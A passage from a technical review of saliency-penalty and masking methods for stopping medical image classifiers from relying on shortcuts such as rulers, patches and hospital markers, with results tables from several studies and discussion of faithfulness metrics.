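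The uncertainty row shows how a shortcut-only test can make training look more successful than it was. Training the network to be unsure when the important regions were missing cut its average confidence on such images from 55.2% to 4.2%, but its accuracy also fell to 10.8% when only the important regions were left. The network had apparently learned to be unsure whenever any regions were replaced, important or not. Low accuracy on shortcut-only images is therefore informative only if accuracy on lesion-only images stays high.

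Alignment did slightly better than sufficiency on the shifted questions, the reverse of the result with clothing images. Ying and colleagues' networks received a few dozen ready-made object regions instead of raw pixels, so moving attribution between regions may have affected the answer more directly. The type of shift also differed, since it changed the mix of questions but not the images.

That difference also limits how far one of their more surprising findings applies. Across many networks, accuracy on ordinary questions correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted questions, and adding the edited-picture tests did not improve the prediction of shifted accuracy. Tests of irrelevant picture regions may be poor predictors when the misleading cue is in the wording of the question. The result is still a reason to measure accuracy under the expected shift directly rather than infer it from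 lesion-only images.

### Localisation with a second map

In the clothing experiments, invariance and alignment improved localisation much more than they improved accuracy. They raised RMA, the share of attribution inside the mask, by up to 14 points on average. Sufficiency, which improved the classifier's behaviour most, raised RMA only modestly.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured localisation with six kinds of saliency map. One was the input gradient used in training, and two were built from the same gradients: SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients. Localisation improved similarly on these three, as one would expect given their shared gradients. The other three, occlusion, LIME and SHAP, hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Their improvements were smaller and less consistent.

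The second group is the more useful check because an occlusion map gives the ruler a high score if covering it changes the logit, whatever the gradient is. If the input gradients move onto the lesion but the occlusion map does not, the network has most likely learned to produce better gradients while still using the ruler. Occlusion is also a better test for classifiers trained with Grad-CAM, since similar methods such as HiResCAM share its coarse grid.

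Ying and colleagues found a further reason to treat localisation with caution when they grouped about four million answers by how faithful the accompanying map was. For the most faithful maps, about 90% of answers were correct when the map agreed fully with the human annotation, and about 12.5% when it agreed least. For unfaithful maps, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy. These results are correlational, so they do not prove that making a faithful map agree better with the annotation improves the answer.

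### Deletion and insertion

Hundal and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on their maps. These tests remove or restore pixels in order of saliency and record the probability of the original class. A faithful map should give a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the standard version, in which deleted pixels become zero and insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image.

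Removing a feature from the toy melanoma with a ruler means setting its input to zero. If a map ranks the ruler first, the probability falls from 99.3% to 88.1% and then to 50%, giving a normalised area of 0.81. If a map ranks the lesion first, the probability falls from 99.3% to 95.3% and then to 50%, giving an area of 0.85. The ruler-first map correctly gets the better, lower score, because the ruler contributes more to this diagnosis than the lesion does.

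The replacement pixels can spoil the test. Black pixels over part of a mole may resemble dark pigment, so removing evidence of melanoma could add new evidence of it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement matters. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free, and tested several types of map on 116 scans. They replaced deleted patches with an extremely dark value, the darkest value in the scan, or an extremely bright value. As a fourth option they blocked the patches inside the transformer's attention layers, so that the network received no information from them at all. These are the deletion areas for some of the maps, where lower is better:

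| Order of deletion | Extremely dark | Darkest in scan | Extremely bright | Blocked in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With extremely dark patches, HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random order, and no map did much better than random. With patches blocked in attention, all the maps clearly beat the random order. The dark value was ten standard deviations below the average intensity, far below any intensity in the scans. Such patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were, so its confidence collapsed in any order and the test barely distinguished good maps from bad ones.

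Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods changed. Gradient attention rollout came first with extremely dark patches and Grad-CAM with the darkest and brightest values, but these differences are well within the confidence intervals. The loss of contrast with a random order is the stronger finding. The ranking also depends on whether the test uses deletion or insertion. With patches blocked in attention, HiResCAM was slightly worse than Grad-SAM at deletion (0.417 and 0.412, where lower is better) but clearly better at insertion (0.583 and 0.525, where higher is better).

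They also averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes, to compare it more fairly with attention maps, which are the same for every class. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the random order's 0.512. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from being specific to one class, so comparing it with an unmodified attention map would partly measure the effect of class specificity.

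The classifier was only 57% accurate. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, but the methods might rank differently on a stronger one. Blocking patches in attention requires a transformer, so a developer with a convolutional network has to choose replacement pixels and should report results for more than one choice. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which optimises maps directly for the insertion and deletion curves, also varies the replacement pixels to test how much its scores depend on them.

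### Why a map of a shortcut can score well

In the clothing experiments, faithfulness did not rise consistently with accuracy or localisation. When backgrounds matched the class in 95% of training images, the sufficiency objective improved accuracy on the shifted test set and reliance on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six types of map. When corner squares were equally strongly correlated with the class, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance and localisation, but faithfulness fell again.

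Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness with the decaying degradation score (DDS). It deletes pixels in steps of 5%, once from most to least salient and once in the opposite order. Let M_i be 1 if the predicted class is still the same after step i of the first run and 0 if it has changed, and let L_i be the same for the second run. With n steps,

DDS = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³.

With 20 steps, the first step counts about six times as much as the tenth. The score is high when deleting the most salient pixels changes the prediction almost immediately and deleting the least salient pixels leaves it unchanged for many steps.

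Suppose an image is divided into 20 equal blocks and two networks each have a perfectly accurate saliency map. The first network relies entirely on a coloured square that fills one block. Its prediction changes at step 1, when that block is deleted, and at step 20 when the blocks are deleted in the opposite order. The score is 5.5, practically the maximum. The second network relies equally on five blocks of clothing, and its prediction changes once three of them are deleted. This happens at step 3 in the first order and step 18 in the opposite order, which gives a score of 3.7.

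The second network uses better evidence and its map is just as accurate, but its deletion score is a third lower because its evidence is spread over more of the image. A small shortcut is easy to find and delete. The deletion score may therefore fall when a penalty succeeds in making a network rely on a lesion instead of a ruler.

Dembinsky and colleagues suspect another reason for the drop with corner squares, which is that the maps moved towards the clothing further than the networks did and so became less accurate about what still influenced the output. Both explanations predict a lower score, but comparing each map with a random order and with an occlusion map on the same network could help tell them apart. If the score fell only because the evidence was more spread out, the occlusion map's score should fall about as much as the gradient map's. In the background example, all six maps,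 including occlusion, lost faithfulness, which fits spread-out evidence at least as well as misleading gradients.

### Better localisation without better deletion scores

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) report a similar split on medical images in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. Their training method, contrastive Grad-CAM consistency (CGC), applies a transformation T, such as a crop or flip, to each image x. It trains the network so that the map of T(x) matches the transformed map of x more closely than it matches the maps of other images in the batch. CGC does not use masks, so the results give little direct evidence about mask penalties.

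A saliency map can be consistent when the image is flipped and still highlight a shortcut. If the flip moves both the tumour and a bright artefact, a map that follows the artefact satisfies the consistency loss just as well as one that follows the tumour.

They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They divided the data into five folds, kept all of a patient's slices in the same fold, and used each fold once for testing. The tumour outlines served only for evaluation. In the table, the pointing game is the share of images whose most salient pixel lies inside the tumour, and region removal is a deletion test that removes whole image regions instead of pixels:

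| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | Higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| RMA | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Localisation improved for all three tumour types, although 82% of the saliency still lay outside the tumour. The insertion score improved, the deletion score got worse and the region-removal score did not change. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation does not establish that the saliency maps are more faithful in general.

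The insertion and deletion areas both rose by 0.05, possibly because the network became slightly more confident about incomplete images in general, with no change in how well the map ranked the pixels. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which cancels an equal rise in both. The difference is 0.37 for both networks in the table.

There were some large differences between tumour types. For meningiomas, the insertion area fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and the deletion area improved from 0.69 to 0.41, both opposite to the average changes. With CGC, the deletion figure had a standard deviation of 0.23 across folds, so it is imprecise.

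Both networks classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but only 3% of the saliency lay inside the tumour after ordinary training and 5% with CGC. Akter and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had predicted tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The maps could therefore be accurate in highlighting other tissue, but Akter and colleagues did not hide the tumour or its surroundings to test which the network needed.

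### Seeds and shuffled masks

Akter and colleagues used a single random seed, so their folds show how results vary between patients but not between training runs. Variation between runs can be as large as the gains that papers on mask penalties report. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 networks differing only in their seed could be more than one percentage point apart in test accuracy. The average was 94.42%, and the luckiest seeds exceeded 95%. Choosing a lucky seed is tuning on the test set, and the paper argues that the chosen network would be no more accurate than the others on new images from the same source.

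The random seed can matter even more when the shortcut no longer predicts the label. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that changing only the seed could substantially change a network's results on deliberately difficult images, because different solutions can fit ordinary training images about equally well. For example, one network may rely mostly on the lesion and another on the ruler.

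If accuracy on the shifted images has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the difference between two methods with five runs each has a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points. A gain of 1.6 points would be weak evidence, while one of 4.8 points would be hard to attribute to chance. The search for λ adds more random variation, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits each time.

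Repeated runs can show that a gain is real but not that the masks caused it. To show that, a developer also needs to train a control with masks from other patients, as suggested earlier for Locus. Ying and colleagues ran a similar control with random annotations. On the shifted questions, their full method raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% with real annotations but lowered it to 33.3% with random ones. Their gain therefore depended on what the annotations marked, whereas a substantial part of the gain in Hundal and colleagues' ultrasound experiments did not.

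## Results on clinical images with known shortcuts

Three experiments from before 2025 tested mask-based training on medical images with a known shortcut, then changed or removed the shortcut at test time. The shortcuts were the hospital where an X-ray was taken or the direction it was taken from, coloured patches beside moles, and the database that supplied the images of each disease. Accuracy rose sharply in some tests and barely changed in others.

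### Hospitals and X-ray views

The four developers of GradMask took part in a follow-up study whose results went against the idea behind their method. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) assumed at the outset that a classifier fails on new data because it uses the wrong part of the image, and that a saliency map shows this. If so, training that moves the map to the right part should also improve accuracy on new data.

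They tested GradMask and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues on a ResNet-18, along with three methods that do not use a saliency map. One of these, activation difference (ActDiff), minimises

classification loss + λ × ‖o(x) − o(x_masked)‖,

where o is the output of the linear layer after the network's average pooling. The masked copy keeps the pixels inside the mask and shuffles those outside, in a new order each time. Shuffling destroys any shapes in the background without leaving a black area that the network could recognise. If a ruler changes the output, the two outputs differ and the loss rises, even if the network's response to the ruler has no slope at that point.

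The adversarial method trains a second network to distinguish the outputs for masked images from those for full images, while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable. The simplest method trains the classifier only on masked copies and tests it on full images.

On artificial images, networks with better saliency maps were also more accurate. Each image contained one or two crosses, and the position of a box in one of the bottom corners revealed the number. In the test images, the corners were swapped. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0, meaning the network followed the box every time. All five mask-based methods prevented this, although training with the two gradient penalties was unstable.

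The first X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from the PadChest collection and 90% of the healthy patients came from a US National Institutes of Health collection. The validation and test sets reversed these proportions. Every image had the same circular mask, which left out the edges because earlier classifiers had often highlighted the shoulders.

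In the second task, detecting pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front). In the 2,696 training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases were X-rayed in one direction, and in the validation and test images 90% were X-rayed in the other. The masks were boxes drawn by radiologists.

The table gives averages over ten seeds. Viviano and colleagues computed the intersection over union (IoU) between the mask and the most salient pixels, selecting as many pixels as the mask contained.

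| Training | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: IoU, gradient | Hospital: IoU, occlusion | View: AUC | View: IoU, gradient | View: IoU, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Masked copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
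| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

On the hospital task, GradMask and ActDiff improved localisation considerably. An IoU of 0.40 means that about 57% of the marked pixels lay inside the circle, and 0.62 means about 77%. Occlusion maps, which neither method used in training, also moved inwards, so the networks probably relied less on the edges. But accuracy improved only slightly. A network trained on data in which the hospital did not predict the diagnosis reached an AUC of 0.93, so GradMask recovered less than a fifth of the AUC lost to the shortcut. The hospital may also affect contrast or texture inside the circle, where the penalty does not apply. Viviano and colleagues likewise suggest that the cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined".

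On the view task, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20. It ranked a healthy patient above a patient with pneumonia in 80% of pairs because it relied on the direction of the beam. GradMask had the best gradient maps but raised the AUC only to about 0.5, which is chance level. ActDiff had the best AUC, but its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training.

The Ross penalty's poor results are weak evidence about the method because the penalty had almost no weight. For both tasks, the search for λ selected 0.0001, the lowest value it allowed.

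Localisation can also improve when there is no shortcut to correct. With the hospital balanced across the two classes, GradMask raised the gradient IoU from 0.48 to 0.55, while the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

### Doubts about the ActDiff result

ActDiff's result on the view task is the paper's most striking example of accuracy rising without better saliency maps, but an experiment in the appendix makes the cause uncertain. The main experiment used λ = 1.6. When Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller values, the search selected a λ of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71 instead of 0.68. They suspect that the penalty is powerful even at very small weights because the pneumonia boxes are small. But at that weight, even a distance of 100 between the two outputs adds only 10⁻¹⁰ to the loss, so it seems more likely that something else produced ActDiff's gain.

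One possible explanation is slow training combined with the choice of when to stop. ActDiff's learning rate was about 240 times lower than that of ordinary training, so the network may have learned the shortcut gradually. Viviano and colleagues kept the version that did best on validation images with the shortcut reversed, which would favour a version from before the network relied heavily on the shortcut. But the search for ordinary training covered the same learning rates and could also have selected a low one. The extra passes over masked copies may also have had an effect, because they can change the averages stored in the network's batch normalisation layers.

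A further experiment supports the explanation based on stopping. Viviano and colleagues gave the validation set the same bias as the training set, fixed λ at 1 and kept the other settings. ActDiff's test AUC on the view task was 0.33, below the 0.37 of ordinary training. The comparison with the earlier experiment is imperfect because ordinary training scored 0.20 there. But none of the methods that use a saliency map or compare masked and full images helped on the view task when the validation data shared the shortcut.

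GradMask did keep its gain on the hospital task, with a test AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. However, its AUC on the biased validation images was 0.98, higher than the 0.93 that a network could reach without the shortcut, so the trained network was probably still using the hospital to some extent.

With the beam direction balanced across the classes, the network trained only on masked copies scored 0.50 on pneumonia, compared with 0.76 for ordinary training. Healthy X-rays have no pneumonia box. If their masks were empty, every healthy training image would have been completely shuffled, and the network could have learned to recognise shuffling instead of health.

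### Coloured patches beside moles

Rieger and colleagues used the ISIC images in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. Their penalty uses contextual decomposition, which splits a logit into β, the part from a chosen group of pixels, and γ, the rest. In the introduction's toy melanoma example, β is 3 for the ruler and γ is 2. The method calculates both parts layer by layer in a forward pass, so training needs no second derivative. It also scores the patch as a whole instead of measuring a slope, so it can still detect the patch's influence when the response is flat.

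A softmax over the two parts turns β into a share, and the loss pushes this share towards zero. In the toy example, the share is 73%. Even with a ruler weight of zero, the share would be 12%, so the loss can also reward the network for raising γ.

The data consisted of 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. A program found the patches by dividing each image into regions of similar colour and selecting those that differed strongly from typical white skin. Rieger and colleagues then trained only the fully connected layers of a pretrained VGG16. The frozen layers could still detect a patch, but the trainable ones could learn to ignore it. The results are averages over three runs:

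| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Ross penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The penalty improved all four scores, and the gains exceeded the reported standard deviations, which were below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1. But leaving out the patched training images achieved much of the same improvement. The penalty outperformed that approach by 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1.

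Neither test set shows clearly whether the network stopped using the patches. For example, if the network computes 2 × lesion − 3 × patch, the second term is zero for every image without patches. It therefore ranks those images as it would if it ignored patches, and the AUC is the same. The AUC on these images can reveal the shortcut only indirectly, if relying on patches made the network learn less about the lesions.

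The full test set adds only benign lesions with patches, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. A network trained in the ordinary way, but without patched images, also reached an AUC of 0.93 on this set, so the lesions beside patches are probably just easier to classify, as Nauta and colleagues also found.

Neither test set contains the dangerous case, a cancer with a patch beside it. Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into photographs of cancers, and repeating their test would show much more directly whether the penalty worked. Rieger and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps in which the patches matter less after training. These maps are useful because the penalty did not use Grad-CAM, but they are only examples.

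The comparison with the Ross penalty is also weak. Rieger and colleagues had only enough memory for batches of 16, and training failed numerically at higher learning rates, so they could not search widely for good settings. They conclude that penalising gradients does not help with complex features. However, on digits with a grey square in the corner, the Ross penalty reached 99.0% accuracy and contextual decomposition reached 97.2%.

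Rieger and colleagues also tested their method on a kind of shortcut that a lesion mask could not remove, because the shortcut was in the colour of the object itself. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in the test images. They penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while neither of two gradient-based penalties did better than the 10% expected from guessing. A similar penalty might make a classifier rely less on a camera's tint, but it would also discourage it from using pigment colour as evidence of melanoma.

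### X-rays from mixed databases

Many public collections of COVID-19 or tuberculosis X-rays contain few or no healthy patients, so researchers take the healthy images from another collection. A classifier can then learn to recognise the source instead of the disease. The original ISNet paper, *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, tests whether penalising LRP relevance outside the lungs prevents this.

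ISNet computes an LRP map for every class and penalises positive and negative background relevance in all of them, so shifting a marker's influence to another class's logit does not avoid the penalty. Training therefore takes longer as the number of classes grows. ISNet also keeps the version of the network with the lowest total loss on validation images, including the saliency term, so a version that uses the background scores worse even if those images share the bias.

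In the first tests, a geometric shape in the background gave away the class. The networks had to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs in chest X-rays. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the three classes:

| Network | Shape matches class | No shape | Shape indicates wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DenseNet-121 | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| Ross penalty | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
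| Guided attention inference | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| Background removed before classification | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

Changing or removing the shape had no effect on ISNet's score, so the penalty changed the classifier as well as its maps. The classifier trained with guided attention inference, the Grad-CAM method that Figueroa and colleagues used on photographs of mouths, still depended on the shape. The ISNet paper argues that training on Grad-CAM can produce maps with a clean background even though the background still influences the output.

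Another test changed only the type of map, replacing LRP with the gradient multiplied by the input. This worked just as well in a 19-layer VGG trained on photographs of dogs, where the F1 score stayed at about 0.55 in all three tests. In the 121-layer DenseNet trained on X-rays, however, the score fell from 0.542 with a matching shape to 0.417 with a misleading one. This difference is surprisingly large for two closely related maps. Bassi and colleagues attribute it to the small constant ε in the LRP rule, which reduces noise and keeps training stable in very deep networks.

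The more realistic tests had no added shapes. For COVID-19, the test images came from hospitals and cities that had not supplied training images. A segmentation network generated the lung masks for the COVID-19 training images. For tuberculosis, the training data combined images of patients from TB Portals with images of healthy people from CheXpert, and the test images came from a third source.

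| Network | COVID-19: F1 | COVID-19: AUC | Tuberculosis: F1 | Tuberculosis: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DenseNet-121 | 0.546 | 0.808 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
| Ross penalty | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.663 | 0.728 |
| Guided attention inference | 0.466 | 0.724 | 0.599 | 0.676 |
| Background removed before classification | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.952 | 0.738 | 0.809 |

Testing only on images from the training sources would have hidden the problem, because ISNet looked slightly worse than the ordinary network on those images. Its F1 score for tuberculosis was 0.974, while the ordinary network's was above 0.985.

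ISNet's improvement came from mistaking other pneumonia for COVID-19 less often. The ordinary network made this error in 608 of the 1,295 images of other pneumonia, and ISNet made it in only four. Both networks correctly classified about 57% of the 370 images of healthy lungs. The ordinary network mistook most of the remaining healthy images for COVID-19, while ISNet mistook most of them for other pneumonia.

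Four errors in 1,295 is remarkably few for two diseases that look similar on an X-ray. Testing on new hospitals rules out shortcuts specific to the old ones, but if the COVID-19 and pneumonia images in the test set also came from different places, a difference in image quality inside the lungs could still help to separate them. The reported intervals measure uncertainty about the scores on these test images, so they don't rule out this possibility.

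### How much comes from ignoring the background

The network that received images without a background could not use anything outside the lungs. For COVID-19, removing the background raised F1 from 0.546 to 0.645, and ISNet scored a further 0.13 higher. For tuberculosis, removing the background raised F1 by only 0.01, while ISNet scored 0.17 above the ordinary network. Ignoring the background therefore cannot fully explain ISNet's gains, unless removing it from the images caused new problems.

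The paper suggests that a network trained on cut-out lungs may base its decisions on their outline, which the cut-out shows very clearly. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* found a comparable effect in MRI scans. Researchers usually remove the skull from such scans before training. This improved the classifier's performance, but the study concludes that it also steered the network towards the volume of the brain. Brain volume is a recognised sign of the disease, so the classifier could perform well without using much of the information in the tissue itself. The study proposes regularising the network as a possible alternative to relying on such preprocessing.

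A saliency penalty has the advantage that the classifier receives whole images, with no artificial outline. The penalty may also regularise the network in ways unrelated to the position of the lungs. A control with masks from other patients would help to separate this effect from that of lung position, but different patients' lungs overlap a good deal, so shifted or upside-down masks would be a stricter test.

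### Tumour type and the choice of slice

The brain tumour slices that Akter and colleagues used, often called the Cheng dataset, contain a shortcut. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) report that classifiers identified the type of tumour with high accuracy even without any information about the tumour itself. They attribute this to the radiologists, who unintentionally put some of their own knowledge into the data when they chose the slices.

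The pituitary gland lies at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour will usually pass through that region, and the surrounding anatomy shows where the slice was taken. A classifier can learn to label slices at this level "pituitary" without using the tumour. This would fit the maps of Akter and colleagues, in which almost none of the saliency for pituitary tumours lay inside the tumour.

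High accuracy on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that a classifier recognises the tumour's appearance. Higher accuracy after training with a mask penalty would not prove that the penalty helped either, because the network could have become better at recognising the slice. Wallis and Buvat report that no other paper using the dataset had mentioned the bias.

It is also unclear what a mask penalty should do here. A tumour's location is legitimate evidence of its type, and a radiologist would use it. But a classifier that relies on location may fail on slices chosen in another way, or on a patient with a different tumour in the same region. A penalty on everything outside the tumour would discourage the network from using the anatomy, but the tumour's position in the frame might still reveal the slice's level. To test whether the network relies on the level, a developer could collect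 slices at the same level with different tumours, or with none.

### Why some penalties worked and others did not

The experiments differ in where the shortcut appears and in what the test images do to it:

| Shortcut | Where it appears | In the test images | Ordinary training | Best saliency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shape on X-rays | Outside the lungs | Misleading | F1 0.195 | F1 0.775 |
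| Patch beside a benign mole | Outside the lesion | Absent | AUC 0.87 | AUC 0.89 |
| Database, COVID-19 | Background, perhaps also lungs | New hospitals | F1 0.546 | F1 0.773 |
| Database, tuberculosis | Background, perhaps also lungs | New source | F1 0.566 | F1 0.738 |
| Hospital, enlarged heart | Probably the whole image | Mostly reversed | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.74 |
| X-ray view, pneumonia | The whole image | Mostly reversed | AUC 0.20 | AUC 0.49 |

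The clearest success came when the shortcut was an object entirely outside the mask. The direction of an X-ray beam, by contrast, changes the appearance of the whole chest, so no outline can separate it from the disease. Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in their clothing images, where training on cut-outs helped less against the tint. They also found only small gains when the shortcut was weakly correlated with the class, because there was then little to correct in the ordinary network.

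The COVID-19 and enlarged-heart tasks both involved differences between sources, so location does not explain everything. One difference between the tasks was the masks. ISNet's lung masks excluded the shoulders, the neck and the letters that technicians place on X-rays. The circular mask removed only the edges of the image, so the classifier could still use much of the tissue outside the lungs and heart.

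The tests also differed in severity. In the enlarged-heart task, most test images reversed the link between hospital and diagnosis, so the network was pushed towards the wrong answer if it still recognised the hospital from lung texture. In the COVID-19 task, the test images came from new hospitals, where what the network had learned about the old ones might be useless rather than misleading. A network that still partly relied on the shortcut could therefore do well on the COVID-19 test and badly on the enlarged-heart test.

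The type of map probably also mattered. LRP worked in a very deep network where gradient multiplied by input did not, and guided attention inference failed even when the shortcut was a simple shape outside the lungs. But GradMask and ISNet differ in their masks, networks and data as well as their maps, so their results cannot be compared directly. Training ISNet on the enlarged-heart data, once with the circular mask and once with lung-and-heart masks, would show how much of the difference comes from the map and how much from the mask.

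## Applying masks to the input or inside the network

If tests show that a saliency penalty has changed the saliency maps but not the diagnoses, developers can instead use the masks to edit the images so that the background is missing or no longer predicts the label. Or they can build a network that computes its prediction from a map, and train that map on the masks.

### Cropping and blacking out

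Cropping keeps only a rectangle around the lesion and enlarges it to the network's input size. Blacking out sets every pixel outside the lesion to zero. *The Effects of Masking in Melanoma Image Classification with CNNs* (Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, 2021) compared five versions of the same skin images. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Crop it, but not too much*, compared nine.

Both studies used 7,818 ISIC images of 6,705 moles and 1,113 melanomas, with masks from a segmentation network. For each version they trained ten VGG16 networks and tested each on a different tenth of the images. The follow-up gives these averages, where specificity is the share of moles and sensitivity the share of melanomas that the network classified correctly:

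| Image version | Accuracy | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.2% | 92.6% | 75.2% |
| Outer 30% black | 89.8% | 92.0% | 76.8% |
| Black outside a central circle | 90.5% | 93.3% | 73.8% |
| Black outside the lesion | 88.5% | 90.5% | 76.2% |
| Black outside a mask enlarged by 10% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 76.4% |
| Cropped to the lesion | 92.6% | 94.7% | 80.1% |
| Cropped to the lesion, rest black | 83.3% | 84.5% | 75.7% |
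| Cropped to the enlarged mask | 92.2% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Cropped to the enlarged mask, rest black | 88.4% | 91.1% | 72.9% |

Cropping alone gave the best results, probably because the lesion then fills more of the network's input. The cropped sets also left out 173 images with suspiciously small masks. If the network had misclassified all of these, leaving them out would have raised accuracy on whole images from 90.2% to 92.2%, but the real effect is probably much smaller.

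Blacking out the remaining skin in the tightly cropped images raised the false alarm rate from 5.3% to 15.5% of moles. The rate also rose on two smaller datasets when the researchers combined cropping with blacking out, although the evidence from the smallest, with 170 images, was weak. Cropping alone brought no clear gain on either of the smaller datasets.

The saliency maps looked better even though the diagnoses got worse. Nunnari and colleagues measured the overlap (intersection over union) between the lesion and the part of the Grad-CAM map above 0.5. For moles in tightly cropped images, blacking out the skin raised this overlap from 0.20 to 0.34. A team that checked only localisation on moles would have concluded that masking had helped.

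One proposed explanation for the drop in specificity when the surrounding skin is blacked out is that a network which finds no sign of melanoma needs an "area of alternative attention", such as healthy skin, to support a benign diagnosis. But blacking out also removes the skin next to the lesion's edge and makes any segmentation error part of the image. Filling the area with skin from other patients could help distinguish these explanations. If specificity recovered, the network would need only some skin in the image, not the skin around that particular lesion.

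Blacking out the outer 30% of the image lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.2% in the first study but made no significant difference in the second. Training length may explain the difference. In the first study, training on whole images produced the best network after 90 epochs on average, out of a maximum of 100, while training on each edited version produced it after about 40. Nunnari and colleagues present this as a saving in training time, but the same figures could arise if training on edited images had stopped at around 50 epochs, which might also have lowered accuracy.

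The follow-up also does not prove that networks ignore the border. It cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which a network reached an AUC of 0.74 with the central 70% of each image removed, compared with 0.88 on whole images. The border therefore contains information that helps predict the diagnosis, and a network that does equally well without the border may still use it when it is available.

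### When the outline reveals the diagnosis

Blacking out the background makes the mask's outline conspicuous. The lesion's real border is legitimate evidence, but the outline also depends on how the mask was made, and in the glaucoma test by Sourget and colleagues this was enough to reveal the diagnosis.

Automatic masks can have the same effect. Nunnari and colleagues had trained their segmentation network only on moles and melanomas. Its masks were often wrong for other kinds of lesion, so they left those lesions out. Suppose a team kept them, and the program returned an almost empty mask for 30% of the images of one disease but only 2% of the images of moles. If there were as many images of the disease as of moles, an almost entirely black image would have a 94% probability of showing the disease.

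A developer can check for this by training a second classifier on the binary masks alone. If it does better than chance, the outlines contain information about the label, and a dermatologist can help decide whether that information is medically sensible.

A classifier trained only on images with the background blacked out has also never learned to ignore a background, so it may fail on whole images. It therefore needs a mask for every new patient, which usually means running a segmentation network first. That network sees the whole photograph, and if a ruler in the photograph changes the shape of the mask, the ruler can still influence the diagnosis.

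### Mixing masked and whole images

Training on both original and masked images may remove the need for a mask at test time. In the clothing experiments of Dembinsky and colleagues, adding foreground-only copies changed the classifier more than penalising its saliency map did. The evidence for melanoma is weaker. In *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification*, Donde (2026) trained InceptionV3 networks on the ISIC 2019 images and made the masked images by replacing the background with white in the 10,015 images that had lesion outlines.

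One network trained on masked images first and whole images second. Others started from the ordinary network and continued on a mixture:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images only | 81.0% | 68.7% | 0.743 |
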